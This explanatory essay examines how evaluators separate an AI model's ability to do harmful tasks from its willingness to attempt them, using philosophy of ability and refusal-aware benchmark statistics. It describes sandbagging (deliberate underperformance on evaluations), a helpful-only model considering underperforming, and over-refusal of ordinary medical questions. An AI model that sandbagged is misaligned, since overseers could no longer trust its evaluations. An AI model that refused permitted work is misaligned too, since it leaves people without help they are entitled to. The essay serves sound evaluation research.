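# Ability and willingness in AI models that refuse harmful tasks

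## What does a refusal leave unknown about an AI model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text and, in many products, also runs code or browses the web. Most developers train their models to decline requests that could lead to serious harm, such as helping with a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A refusal is an output that openly declines a request instead of attempting it. Refusals are easy to see and count, but they are poor evidence about ability, because a model may refuse a task whether or not it could do it well.

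Competence is a general ability that a model has, whether or not it uses it; AI developers usually call this "capability". Willingness is how readily a model attempts a task when asked, which evaluators call a "propensity". Philosophers have debated for more than a century what it means to say that someone can do something she never chooses to do. Models that refuse tasks raise much the same problem, but researchers can copy a model, alter the copy and give it the same request.

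### Where the knowledge and the refusals come from

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts these weights, which store whatever the model has learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes the usual stages of developing a model. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples, largely from the internet, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the network typically learns to predict the next fragment of a passage, and it picks up a lot of grammar, history and chemistry as it gets better at this. Developers clean the data beforehand, and some remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge. The network still learns from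 any such documents they miss.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small amount of data. They may train it on examples of good answers, and may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalizes others. Safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, uses the same methods. Typically, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals, or human raters rank refusals above answers that comply. This training adjusts the model's weights until it is likely to refuse requests of that kind.

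Safety training rewards a model based on its output, so a refusal earns the same reward whether the network still encodes the answer or never did. Good results from this training are therefore evidence about willingness, but they don't show whether the knowledge remains. Removing documents before pretraining, by contrast, targets ability directly.

A finished AI product usually contains more than the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. One common component is a content filter, or classifier, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it rates as harmful, without changing the model's weights.

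In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers that react to topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among others. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of vetted partners, came with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a classifier reacts in the consumer version of Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anyone who had seen only Fable 5's results would have badly underestimated what the shared weights could do.

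Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November versions also share one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still answers the cybersecurity requests blocked in these versions, while a newer model, Opus 5, answers the blocked biology requests. When such a product turns a user away, a filter may have blocked the request without the model refusing it, in which case the episode is not even evidence that the model was unwilling.

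### Four models with the same score

Suppose an evaluator gives four AI models the same 100 questions that a criminal hacker might ask, and awards one point for each answer that would work.

- **The refusing model** declines all 100 questions and scores zero. Nobody has established what it would do with them if it answered.
- **The sandbagging model** answers all 100 questions, gets every one wrong on purpose and scores zero. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation, so that the model appears less able than it is. Answering in earnest, this model would get 80 right.
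- **The model that succeeds only after its safety training is removed** declines all 100 questions, however the evaluator words them, and scores zero. Researchers then undo the safety training in a copy, and the copy gets 80 right.
- **The ignorant model** attempts all 100 questions in earnest, gets every one wrong and scores zero. It lacks the knowledge.

An evaluator who reads the answers as well as the score will do somewhat better, since refusals look different from mistakes. But the refusing model and the model with the altered copy gave the same 100 refusals, and a careful sandbagger's errors may look just like the ignorant model's. More questions of the same kind would not help. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry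 out radically different computations. They worry mainly about high scores, which a model can reach by a brittle shortcut as well as by sound reasoning, but the point applies equally to a score of zero.

The altered copy is, strictly, a different model, and the training that removed the refusals may also have taught it something. Whether its 80 correct answers show what the original could do is disputed.

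A real model can be both unwilling and unable to do a harmful task. In July 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, an organised effort to sway public opinion, without human direction. The fully trained model refused. A version without the training to refuse performed well below the level that an autonomous campaign would need. The test suggests that Opus 5 was also unable to run such a campaign, which its refusals alone would not have shown.

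### Measuring competence and willingness

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, offer a more exact way to draw the distinction. They treat both capabilities and propensities as dispositions, that is, stable properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. Fragility is the stock example. A wine glass is fragile while it stands untouched in the cupboard, because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. For an AI system they write the disposition as a conditional probability,

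p(v | π, θ),

where v is the behaviour of interest, π the features of the situation and θ the properties of the system. To measure a disposition, an evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π and records how often v occurs.

Capabilities and propensities depend on different parts of π. A capability is revealed by varying the difficulty of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, while a propensity is revealed by varying the incentives, such as whether a request presents a harmful act as justified or whether there are signs that somebody is monitoring the exchange. This gives a rough way to tell apart two of the zeros in the invented test. Easier questions on the same subject should at some point raise the ignorant model's score, while the refusing model will stay at zero as long as the questions remain recognisably harmful. A sandbagging model could imitate either pattern.

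Voudouris and colleagues accept that the method is hard to apply to dangerous tasks, because a system might be able to produce a route to a toxic chemical but never do so in any situation that an evaluator could ethically set up. They suggest testing harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They say the main scientific difficulty is finding tasks that share the relevant structure.

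Evaluators rely heavily on elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. They may reword the question, provide tools or fine-tune the model. A developer can also avoid refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic used one for much of its work on the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5, including the sessions in which outside experts probed the model for dangerous assistance.

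Testing a helpful-only model removes much of the difficulty that refusals create for measuring ability, though perhaps not all of it. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks that were harmful or had both peaceful and harmful uses, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The company had not directly compared this version, an earlier snapshot, with the finished model, but expected the two to have broadly similar abilities in the areas that matter for risk. An estimate of what the finished model could do depends on both of these judgments, which may well be right.

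### What makes a competence harmful

A skill counts as harmful only because of how its output would be used, and the same skill often has several uses. Finding flaws in software is an example. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test, and that the makers of the Firefox browser had worked with successive Claude models to find and remove bugs. An attacker would want the same list of bugs in order to exploit them.

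In an exercise Anthropic commissioned for Mythos 5, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the six teams included a plant-disease specialist. Two of the teams without a plant-disease specialist beat all three that had one, on both scientific quality and feasibility. Although six teams is a very small sample, Anthropic regarded the exercise as its strongest single piece of evidence on whether the model could stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel biological weapon. The participants produced only protective work, and the model had no reason to refuse, but the result was still evidence about a harmful ability because protecting a crop and making such a weapon draw on much the same knowledge.

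A developer needs to measure a model's ability to do harmful tasks to decide what protection the model requires, and measuring that ability does not mean endorsing its use. Anthropic found it difficult to say whether Mythos 5 could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It decided to treat the model as if it could, so it kept real-time classifiers, access restrictions and security against theft in place.

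### Why the difference matters for risk

If a model is able but unwilling to do a harmful task, safety depends on the model staying unwilling and on nobody getting around its refusals. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove and that the developer cannot recall the models afterwards. Even when the weights stay private, refusals sometimes fail and users obtain harmful outputs.

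Someone could also obtain a model's knowledge by stealing its weights, which would not include the filters that ran alongside them. Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The company did not believe that such states were prioritizing this kind of attack.

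None of this works the same way on the model that lacks the knowledge to do the harmful task. Stealing it wouldn't help a thief do the task, and removing any refusals would only make it give bad answers more readily. To make it dangerous, someone would have to supply what is missing, through further training or by giving it the right documents and tools, and would first need to have that material or know where to find it. A lack of knowledge isn't permanent protection either, because the developer's next model may have learned more.

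A developer may also mistake a model that can't do a harmful task for one that won't, and add unnecessary filters that get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company set Fable's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered on average in under 5% of sessions. Blocking some harmless requests may be reasonable for a model whose cybersecurity abilities could do serious damage without safeguards, but it would be hard to defend for a model that lacks those abilities.

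### Two questions in the word "can"

A locksmith who tells a stranger "I can't open that door for you" may lack the skill or may be turning the stranger away. Ordinary speech lets "can" cover both, and so does much talk about what AI models can do. One question is what the model would achieve if it attempted the task. The other is whether it would attempt it. Leaving lucky accidents aside, the two combine in a simple product:

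P(harmful output) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

The product is zero whenever either factor is zero. The ignorant model failed in all 100 attempts, which is fair evidence that its second factor is low. An evaluator who mistakes the sandbagging model's wrong answers for honest attempts will also estimate its second factor as near zero, when it is actually 0.8. Testing the altered copy also gives 0.8, but the copy is no longer quite the original model. The refusing model made no attempts, so there is no evidence from which to estimate its second factor. Yet the second factor determines what the model can do according to the conditional analysis, which holds that an agent can do something if and only if it would do it if it tried.

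## Would the model succeed if it tried?

Under the conditional analysis, an agent is able to do something when it would succeed if it tried, even if it never tries. On this view, a pharmacist who would rather lose her licence than harm a customer can still mix a lethal dose, because she would succeed if she tried, and her unwillingness is no evidence that she lacks the ability.

### An idea from the free will debate

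David Hume gave an early version of this account of ability in 1748. He wrote that liberty is "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", and that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains that Hume also hoped to show that the dispute over liberty and necessity was merely about words.

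The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore used the idea around 1911 to defend the view that people could have acted differently even if determinism is true and earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. According to Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Moore held that "she could have done otherwise" in effect means "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to". Vetter adds that Moore moved between several versions of the "if" clause without separating them. Choosing, deciding, intending and trying differ slightly, and only trying has an obvious counterpart in AI evaluation, where people already count attempts.

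The analysis gets most everyday cases right. An ordinary adult would succeed if she tried to write her name and fail if she tried to compose a symphony, which roughly matches what we say she can and can't do. Even a philosopher who thinks the analysis is false has to explain why it comes so close. Well-known counterexamples include J. L. Austin's good golfer who misses an easy putt and Keith Lehrer's case of someone whose aversion to red sweets keeps him from ever choosing one.

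The analysis seems well suited to a model that refuses, because the "if" clause assumes that the model attempts the task, which is what it won't do. Some recent versions are even closer to what evaluators do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Romy Jaster on which an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. That proportion is close to a benchmark score, except that it counts only the situations in which the agent intends to succeed.

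### What trying could mean for a language model

We can usually tell whether a person is attempting a task. This is harder with a language model, which only produces text. A flat refusal is clearly not an attempt, but other outputs are ambiguous. If someone asks how to exploit a particular software flaw and gets a general lecture on network security, the model may have tried to answer and done it badly, or it may have changed the subject.

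In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By "the model" they mean the network itself, with its weights and architecture. They count everything else about the test as "background conditions", including the wording of the prompt and the procedure that picks each next word. In full, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across questions: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, then the model succeeds at the task.

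Harding and Sharadin mention explanation to rule out success by coincidence. They imagine a man called Kevin who reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries, but only because he sorts battered vases from well-kept ones and the forgeries happen to be battered. Kevin succeeds without being able to detect forgeries. They also cite BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Much of that success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and the scores dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer.

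A good explanation lets us predict what would happen if things were different. So Harding and Sharadin propose a test with two conditions, both of which an output must meet to count as directed at a task:

- the output changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task;
- the output stays the same when someone alters the input in a way that does not matter to the task.

Their example is addition. A model asked for 23 + 34 answers 57. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would be the same, but replacing 23 with 24 would not change it, so the model would not be adding. If the prompt had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60, the model might still have answered 57. Writing "plus" in place of the plus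 sign would then probably produce a different number, even though the sum is the same.

A model can pass this test even if its answer is wrong. For example, a model could pass if it answers 58, changes to 59 when 23 becomes 24, and stays at 58 when the question is reworded, because it tried to add even though it got the sum wrong.

A refusal fails the test on the first condition. A model that refuses questions about two different software flaws gives no answer to either, although a real answer would have to be different for each. An evaluator has to compare answers rather than wording, because many refusals mention the subject they decline to discuss, so their wording changes with the question.

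Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. In translation, for instance, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. It can also be unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question to rule out a memorised answer. More generally, behaviour alone never determines which explanation of it is best, and they expect that researchers will need to look inside the network in some cases.

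### Discarding the outputs that were not attempts

With a test of trying in hand, Harding and Sharadin describe an evaluation in five steps.

1. Decide what will count as doing the task, and write many questions on that basis. For addition the questions are pairs of numbers and success means giving the sum.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different ways of wording the prompt, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
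3. Put every question to the model and record the output.
4. Check each output with a test of trying chosen in advance, and throw away the outputs that were not attempts.
5. If there is some set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the questions that it tried, conclude that it is able to do the task. If there is none, conclude that it is not.

Step 4 makes this procedure different from an ordinary benchmark, where a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. It excludes refusals, which can raise the score, and lucky or memorised successes, which can lower it. It is very important to choose the test for what counts as an attempt in advance, because an evaluator who decided afterwards could discard every failure as half-hearted and get a perfect score.

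Step 5 uses the model's performance under the best set of conditions rather than the average, which makes sense for a measure of competence. If a model adds correctly when the prompt includes worked examples and badly when it does not, the poor results show only that some prompts suit it less well. A negative conclusion therefore depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched for favourable conditions, since a model that fails with three wordings of a prompt might succeed with a fourth.

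The definition has had some influence outside philosophy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, uses it to define what capability evaluations are meant to measure.

### What safety training changes

Harding and Sharadin argue that, for most capabilities, safety training by reinforcement learning from human feedback changes how often a model tries a task but not whether it would succeed if it tried. In terms of the two probabilities given earlier, the training lowers P(attempt) for harmful tasks and leaves P(success, given an attempt) about the same.

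Researchers give several reasons to think that refusal training leaves a model's harmful skills intact. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and some prompts get past it. When a skill returns that neither the new data nor the prompt supplied, the most likely explanation is that the model never lost it. The small size of the change is weaker evidence, since even a small change to the weights could remove a narrow skill.

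*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models and found that those that best resisted pressure to give harmful answers did not give less usable ones when they did comply. This gives some support to the idea that resistance and competence vary separately, although a comparison between different models can't show what safety training did to any one of them.

Harding and Sharadin point out that prompting a model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries, but not more likely to try. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt can instead make the model more likely to try, by making clear which task it is supposed to attempt.

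### Seventeen right out of twenty

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about breaking into computer systems. The model refuses 180 and attempts 20, of which it gets 17 right. If the evaluator counts refusals as errors, the score is 17 out of 200, or 8.5%. If the evaluator follows Harding and Sharadin and discards the refusals, the score is 17 out of 20, or 85%. The first score is 10% of the second because the model attempted 10% of the questions.

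Twenty attempts are not many, so the 85% needs a margin of error. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share correct (0.85), n the number of attempts (20) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 64% to 95%. Had the model attempted all 200 questions and got 170 right, the score would again have been 85%, but the interval would have run only from about 79% to 89%.

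The attempt rate is worth reporting alongside the score. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue that many tests of propensities confuse them with competence or with refusal mechanisms. They measured four propensities, including risk aversion, on questions easy enough that lack of skill would not hold a model back. Propensity and competence together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. None of the four propensities was a readiness to carry out harmful requests, so the result supports the general approach of measuring both more than any particular way of scoring refusals.

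Something close to the invented case has happened with a real product. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, gave Fable 5 and three other models ordinary medical and biological questions, and recorded refusals separately from errors. The other three almost never refused the text questions. Fable 5 often did, and its scores depended heavily on how the refusals were counted:

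| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Score, refusals as errors | Score on questions answered | Other models, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 222 of 1,273 | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3–96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 200 of 1,000 | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7–76.6% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 305 of 2,450 | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5–54.6% |

On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 ranks last of the four models by one scoring method and first by the other, which counts only the questions it answered. The second ranking is slightly unfair to the other models, whose scores also include the questions Fable 5 refused.

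Many of these refusals may not have come from the model. Of the 305 on MedXpertQA, 266 contained no text, and Okonkwo and colleagues take this as a sign that something like a content filter blocked the request before the model answered. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning and look like attempts that a filter interrupted. An evaluator who discards them as refusals loses evidence of the model's competence.

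### Are the answered questions like the refused ones?

The interval of 64% to 95% accounts only for chance, not for differences between the 20 questions the model attempted and the 180 it refused. The two groups probably do differ, because the model's training determined which questions it refused. If the model would have got all 180 refused questions wrong, its score on the full set would be 8.5%. If it would have got them all right, the score would be 98.5%. The test can't narrow that range without a further assumption about the refused questions.

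The questions the model attempted might be easier than the ones it refused. Suppose the 20 it attempted asked for textbook definitions, the 180 it refused asked for working attacks, and it would get only 10% of the attacks right. It would then score 35 out of 200 on the full set, or 17.5%, and the 85% would accurately reflect how well it knows definitions.

The questions a model attempts might be the ones that sound innocent. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, reports that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. A model may refuse a request with alarming keywords but miss a hazard hidden in a data file. This is bad for safety, but it could make ability easier to measure. If wording alone decides what the model refuses, the refused questions may be no harder than the others, and its score on the questions it attempts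 may predict fairly well how it would do on the rest.

Refusals often cluster by subject. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets agents three tasks related to biosecurity, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of one task, while only GPT-5.4 refused any samples of another. Because those three models never attempted the first task, there are no attempts to score, and good results on the other tasks are at best indirect evidence of how well they would do on it.

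On MedQA, 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals were on questions from the exam's first stage, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. But the refused questions do not seem to have been especially hard. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, 222 by refusing and 36 by answering incorrectly. The other three models all answered the same 215 of those 258 correctly, so every other model got at least 179 of the refused questions right. This makes it much more plausible that Fable 5 would have done well on the questions it refused, though it could still lack knowledge that the other models have.

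On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and gave one unreadable response, which left six to score. Its first diagnosis was right in four of them, with a Wilson interval of about 30% to 90%. When the researchers reworded the refused cases, it answered 104 and got the first diagnosis right in 39.4% of them, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models on the full set. Okonkwo and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the 104 cases were not a representative sample. Many of the refusals involved inherited metabolic diseases in children, while the cases that Fable 5 had answered in one part of the test were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults.

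Harding and Sharadin warn that the more outputs an evaluator discards in step 4, the less reliable the conclusion in step 5. They say we should be wary of claims about ability in areas where a model tries only a very narrow range of questions. There they suggest a measure of success that does not depend on behaviour, such as whether the network internally represents the information the task requires. The invented model tried only 20 of the 200 questions. Its 85% score is good evidence that it can answer questions like those 20, but how well that evidence applies to the other 180 depends on how similar they are.

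### Is this really trying?

Philosophers of action often explain trying in terms of the will. Harding and Sharadin admit that their notion of trying is less demanding, and say it doesn't matter whether it really counts as trying. An obvious objection is that they have kept the word but dropped what made the conditional analysis attractive. When we say that the pharmacist would succeed if she tried, we imagine her wanting the result and doing her best to bring it about. A model's output can vary with the question in the right way without any such desire or effort.

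A more demanding notion of trying would be hard to apply, however. It would presumably require a model to have intentions, and whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions is in dispute. Goldstein and Levinstein examine the question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Evaluators would have to settle it before they could test a model.

Human abilities also provide a case for thinness. Vetter argues that people constantly exercise abilities without trying. A cyclist who nearly slips on a wet road keeps herself upright with small movements she has no time to choose or intend. Some abilities are even best exercised without trying. Vetter raises this against theories that tie ability to intention, but the cyclist's movements would do well on a test like Harding and Sharadin's, since they change with the tilt of the bicycle and not with the colour of the passing cars.

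The thin notion causes more trouble with answers that hold something back. Suppose a model correctly identifies a software flaw but leaves out the steps an attacker would need. The output changes when the question is about a different flaw and stays the same when only the wording changes, so it passes the two-part test as an attempt to provide a working attack, and the evaluator marks it wrong. But the better explanation may be that the output was directed at a safe, partial answer, in which case it was not an attempt at the attack and step 4 should have removed it. To decide between these explanations, the evaluator would need a variation for which they predict different outputs, such as a question about an equally difficult but harmless flaw. If all three wrong answers in the invented test were partial answers of this sort, discarding them would raise the score given an attempt from 85%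 to 100%.

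## What does it show when a model tries and fails?

Once an evaluator has separated a model's attempts from its refusals, some of the attempts will usually be failures. People often fail at things they can do, and philosophers have long used such cases against the conditional analysis of ability. The analysis seems to imply that a model that tried and failed lacks the ability, because it can't be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

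### The putt that Austin missed

The best-known case comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin's *Ifs and Cans* (1956). Austin grants some plausibility to the idea that "I could have done it" means that I would have succeeded if I had tried. In a footnote, though, he imagines missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He can't mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try.

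The example is aimed at one half of the analysis, the claim that anyone who can do something would do it if she tried. In other words, it denies that the conditional is a necessary condition for ability:

1. Austin could have holed the putt.
2. If the conditional analysis is right, it follows that he would have holed it if he tried.
3. He tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he tried.
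4. Therefore the conditional analysis is wrong.

Step 3 depends on how a conditional works when its "if" clause is true. Philosophers usually judge "she would succeed if she tried" by looking at the possible situations in which she tries that are most like the actual one. Jaster (2020) points out in *Agents' Abilities* that when the agent has actually tried, the actual situation is always among these. Some philosophers would also count other, very similar situations, but a single failure among them still makes the conditional false.

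Austin grants that he might have holed the putt if the green had been a little smoother, but his claim is that he could have holed it under "conditions as they precisely were". He adds that further experiments may confirm his belief that he could have done it that time. An opponent can still insist that something must have caused the miss and made him unable to succeed. Austin thinks a modern belief in science may lead us to accept this, but that this belief conflicts with the traditional meaning of "can", on which a human ability is liable to fail now and then for no reason. His argument relies on how we ordinarily use the word, so it will not persuade someone who thinks we use it loosely.

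### Could he have holed that very putt?

One way to repair the analysis is to add a condition, so that an agent can do something if trying would lead to success as long as nothing interfered. Jaster finds a version of this in the work of Bruce Aune and objects that nobody could list everything that might interfere. If "interference" just means whatever makes an attempt fail, the repaired analysis is trivial, since anyone would succeed at anything as long as nothing made them fail. Similarly, when a model gets a question wrong, evaluators may be tempted to blame the prompt, the tools or the time limit. Some of these explanations will be correct, but an evaluator who accepts all of them can never conclude that a model lacks an ability.

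Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1962 paper by Locke, is that the golfer had the general ability to sink short putts but lacked the specific ability, meaning that he was not in a position to hole this putt at this moment. On this view, the conditional analysis is only about specific ability. This makes the analysis consistent, but it contradicts what Austin says about the putt. Vetter and Jaster (2017) illustrate the problem in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* with another example. If you try to pick up a coin and it slips, anyone who gives this reply has to say that you were unable to pick it up in that situation.

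Some philosophers accept that trying and failing shows the lack of a specific ability. Jaster lists G. H. von Wright among them, and Michael Fara among those who think a specific ability can survive a failure. The reply has a more practical drawback for someone testing an AI model. Competence is a general ability, so if the conditional analysis covers only specific ability, an evaluator cannot use it to explain what a model's competence consists in.

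Jaster's own theory requires only a high enough proportion of successes across the relevant situations, so it easily handles the general case. A good golfer holes nearly all the short putts he intends to hole, and one miss hardly changes the proportion. Jaster distinguishes this proportion, the "modal success rate", from the agent's track record, which covers only what has actually happened. The track record is evidence about the rate, but it can make the rate look higher or lower than it is.

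It is less clear whether Jaster's theory gives Austin everything he wanted. Which situations are relevant depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed only the golfer's stable skills, he could have holed the putt. But if we hold fixed everything about the actual situation, as Austin's words suggest, the only situation left is the one in which he intended to hole the putt and missed. Jaster calls the ability in question there a "particular ability" and says that a single failure shows its absence. So Austin's claim holds only if "conditions as they precisely were" leaves out some detail, perhaps the exact movement of the golfer's hands.

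### The darts player who hit the bull once

A lucky success raises the opposite problem. Kenny (1976), in *Human Abilities and Dynamic Modalities*, describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't repeat it, because he lacks the ability. Kenny also says he can't spell "seize". He is never sure of the order of the "e" and the "i", so he guesses and is right half the time. He concludes that doing something does not show that one is able to do it.

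Austin wrote that if a man does something, it follows in ordinary English that he has the ability to do it. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends a version of this view with a new kind of evidence, namely what people say about the probability that someone is able to do something.

Mandelkern gives the example of Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Mandelkern thinks the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm is obviously 0.1%. If being able required real control or a good success rate, the chance would be zero, because we already know that Susie has neither.

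One might suspect that people are answering an easier question, about whether she will hit it. Mandelkern tests this with a basketball player, Ginger, who makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of being brought on to take one. The chance that she will make a free throw is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, but when the coach asks what the chance is that she can make one, the natural answer is 10%. In such cases, Mandelkern proposes,

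P(able to do it) = P(does it, given that she tries).

The right-hand side is the same quantity as the chance of success given an attempt, which an evaluator estimates by discarding refusals.

The evidence is fairly thin, consisting mostly of Mandelkern's own intuitions and informal polling. Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, holds that the principle that success entails ability has counterexamples, and that it appeals to us because it resembles two valid principles. Mandelkern's argument also gives little support to Austin's claim that a golfer who missed a putt could have holed it. The simple conditional is false of a golfer who tried and missed. Mandelkern prefers a more complicated version, on which it is enough that some available action would have led to success if the golfer had tried it. Perhaps aiming slightly to the left was such an action, but that is not what Austin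 had in mind.

More importantly for testing models, Mandelkern's argument is about single occasions. If Susie hits the bullseye at 3 pm, she was able to hit it at 3 pm. Mandelkern expects everyone to agree that this does not make her generally able to hit bullseyes, and thinks Kenny conflated the two claims. A single hit or miss is not enough to establish whether she has the general ability.

### Drawing again from the same model

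Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. This lets evaluators run Austin's "further experiments" much more strictly than he could. A golfer who putts again does so on a slightly different green and remembers the miss, whereas an evaluator can put the same question to the same weights a thousand times, each time in a new conversation with no trace of the others.

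The model's random choices come from a number generator. An evaluator who also fixes the generator's starting point, called the seed, can in principle get the same wrong answer every time. If the seed is part of the "conditions as they precisely were", the model could not have answered correctly on that occasion. But the seed isn't part of what the model has learned, so when measuring competence it makes sense to vary the seed and count how often the model succeeds.

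A single attempt is weak evidence of a model's success rate. After one failure, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 95%, since a model with a higher rate would fail less than one time in twenty. After one success, she can conclude only that the rate is above 5%, and only if she did not keep trying until something worked. If it took 50 attempts to get one good answer, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%.

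A low rate can still matter, because people can sample a model many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The average number of successes in 50 attempts is 2.5.

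The calculation assumes that the model has a 5% chance of success on every attempt at the task. A model could instead score 5% on a benchmark by always getting the same one question in twenty right and always getting the others wrong. If it were asked one of the others 50 times, it would give 50 wrong answers, and 50 attempts at a randomly chosen question would still have a 5% chance of producing at least one right answer. To tell these two models apart, an evaluator has to ask each question several times and look at each one's results separately.

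### What sixty failures can bound

Failures become informative when there are many of them. Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a task and every one fails. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 60 failures the limit is about 4.9%, almost the rate in the previous example. A model just under that limit would still have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in another 50 attempts.

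| Genuine failures in a row | Success rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 50 more attempts, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

An evaluator who wants to rule out even a rare success needs thousands of failures. Collecting them is affordable for short written answers but may be much too expensive for tasks that take an agent several hours. The resulting limit on the model's success rate applies only to the wording and tools tested, and only if the model was not failing on purpose.

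Sixty refusals belong in the first row of the table because they contain no attempts. With n at zero, every success rate from 0% to 100% remains possible. If the model had refused 40 times and tried and failed 20 times, the upper limit on its success rate would be 13.9%. An evaluator who counted all 60 as failures would report a limit of 4.9%, which the evidence doesn't support.

Kenny noticed the reverse mistake of inferring ability from the absence of failure. If "she can do it" meant only that she does not try and fail, someone who never tries would be able to do everything. As Kenny puts it, "one becomes omnipotent by never trying". A model that refused every request would count as able to do all of them. Defenders of the conditional analysis usually avoid this by asking what would happen if the agent did try.

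Refusals do put an upper bound on willingness. By the same formula, sixty refusals in a row show with 95% confidence that the model attempts such requests less than about 4.9% of the time. This bound no longer holds once a user finds a wording that the model doesn't refuse.

### How often is often enough?

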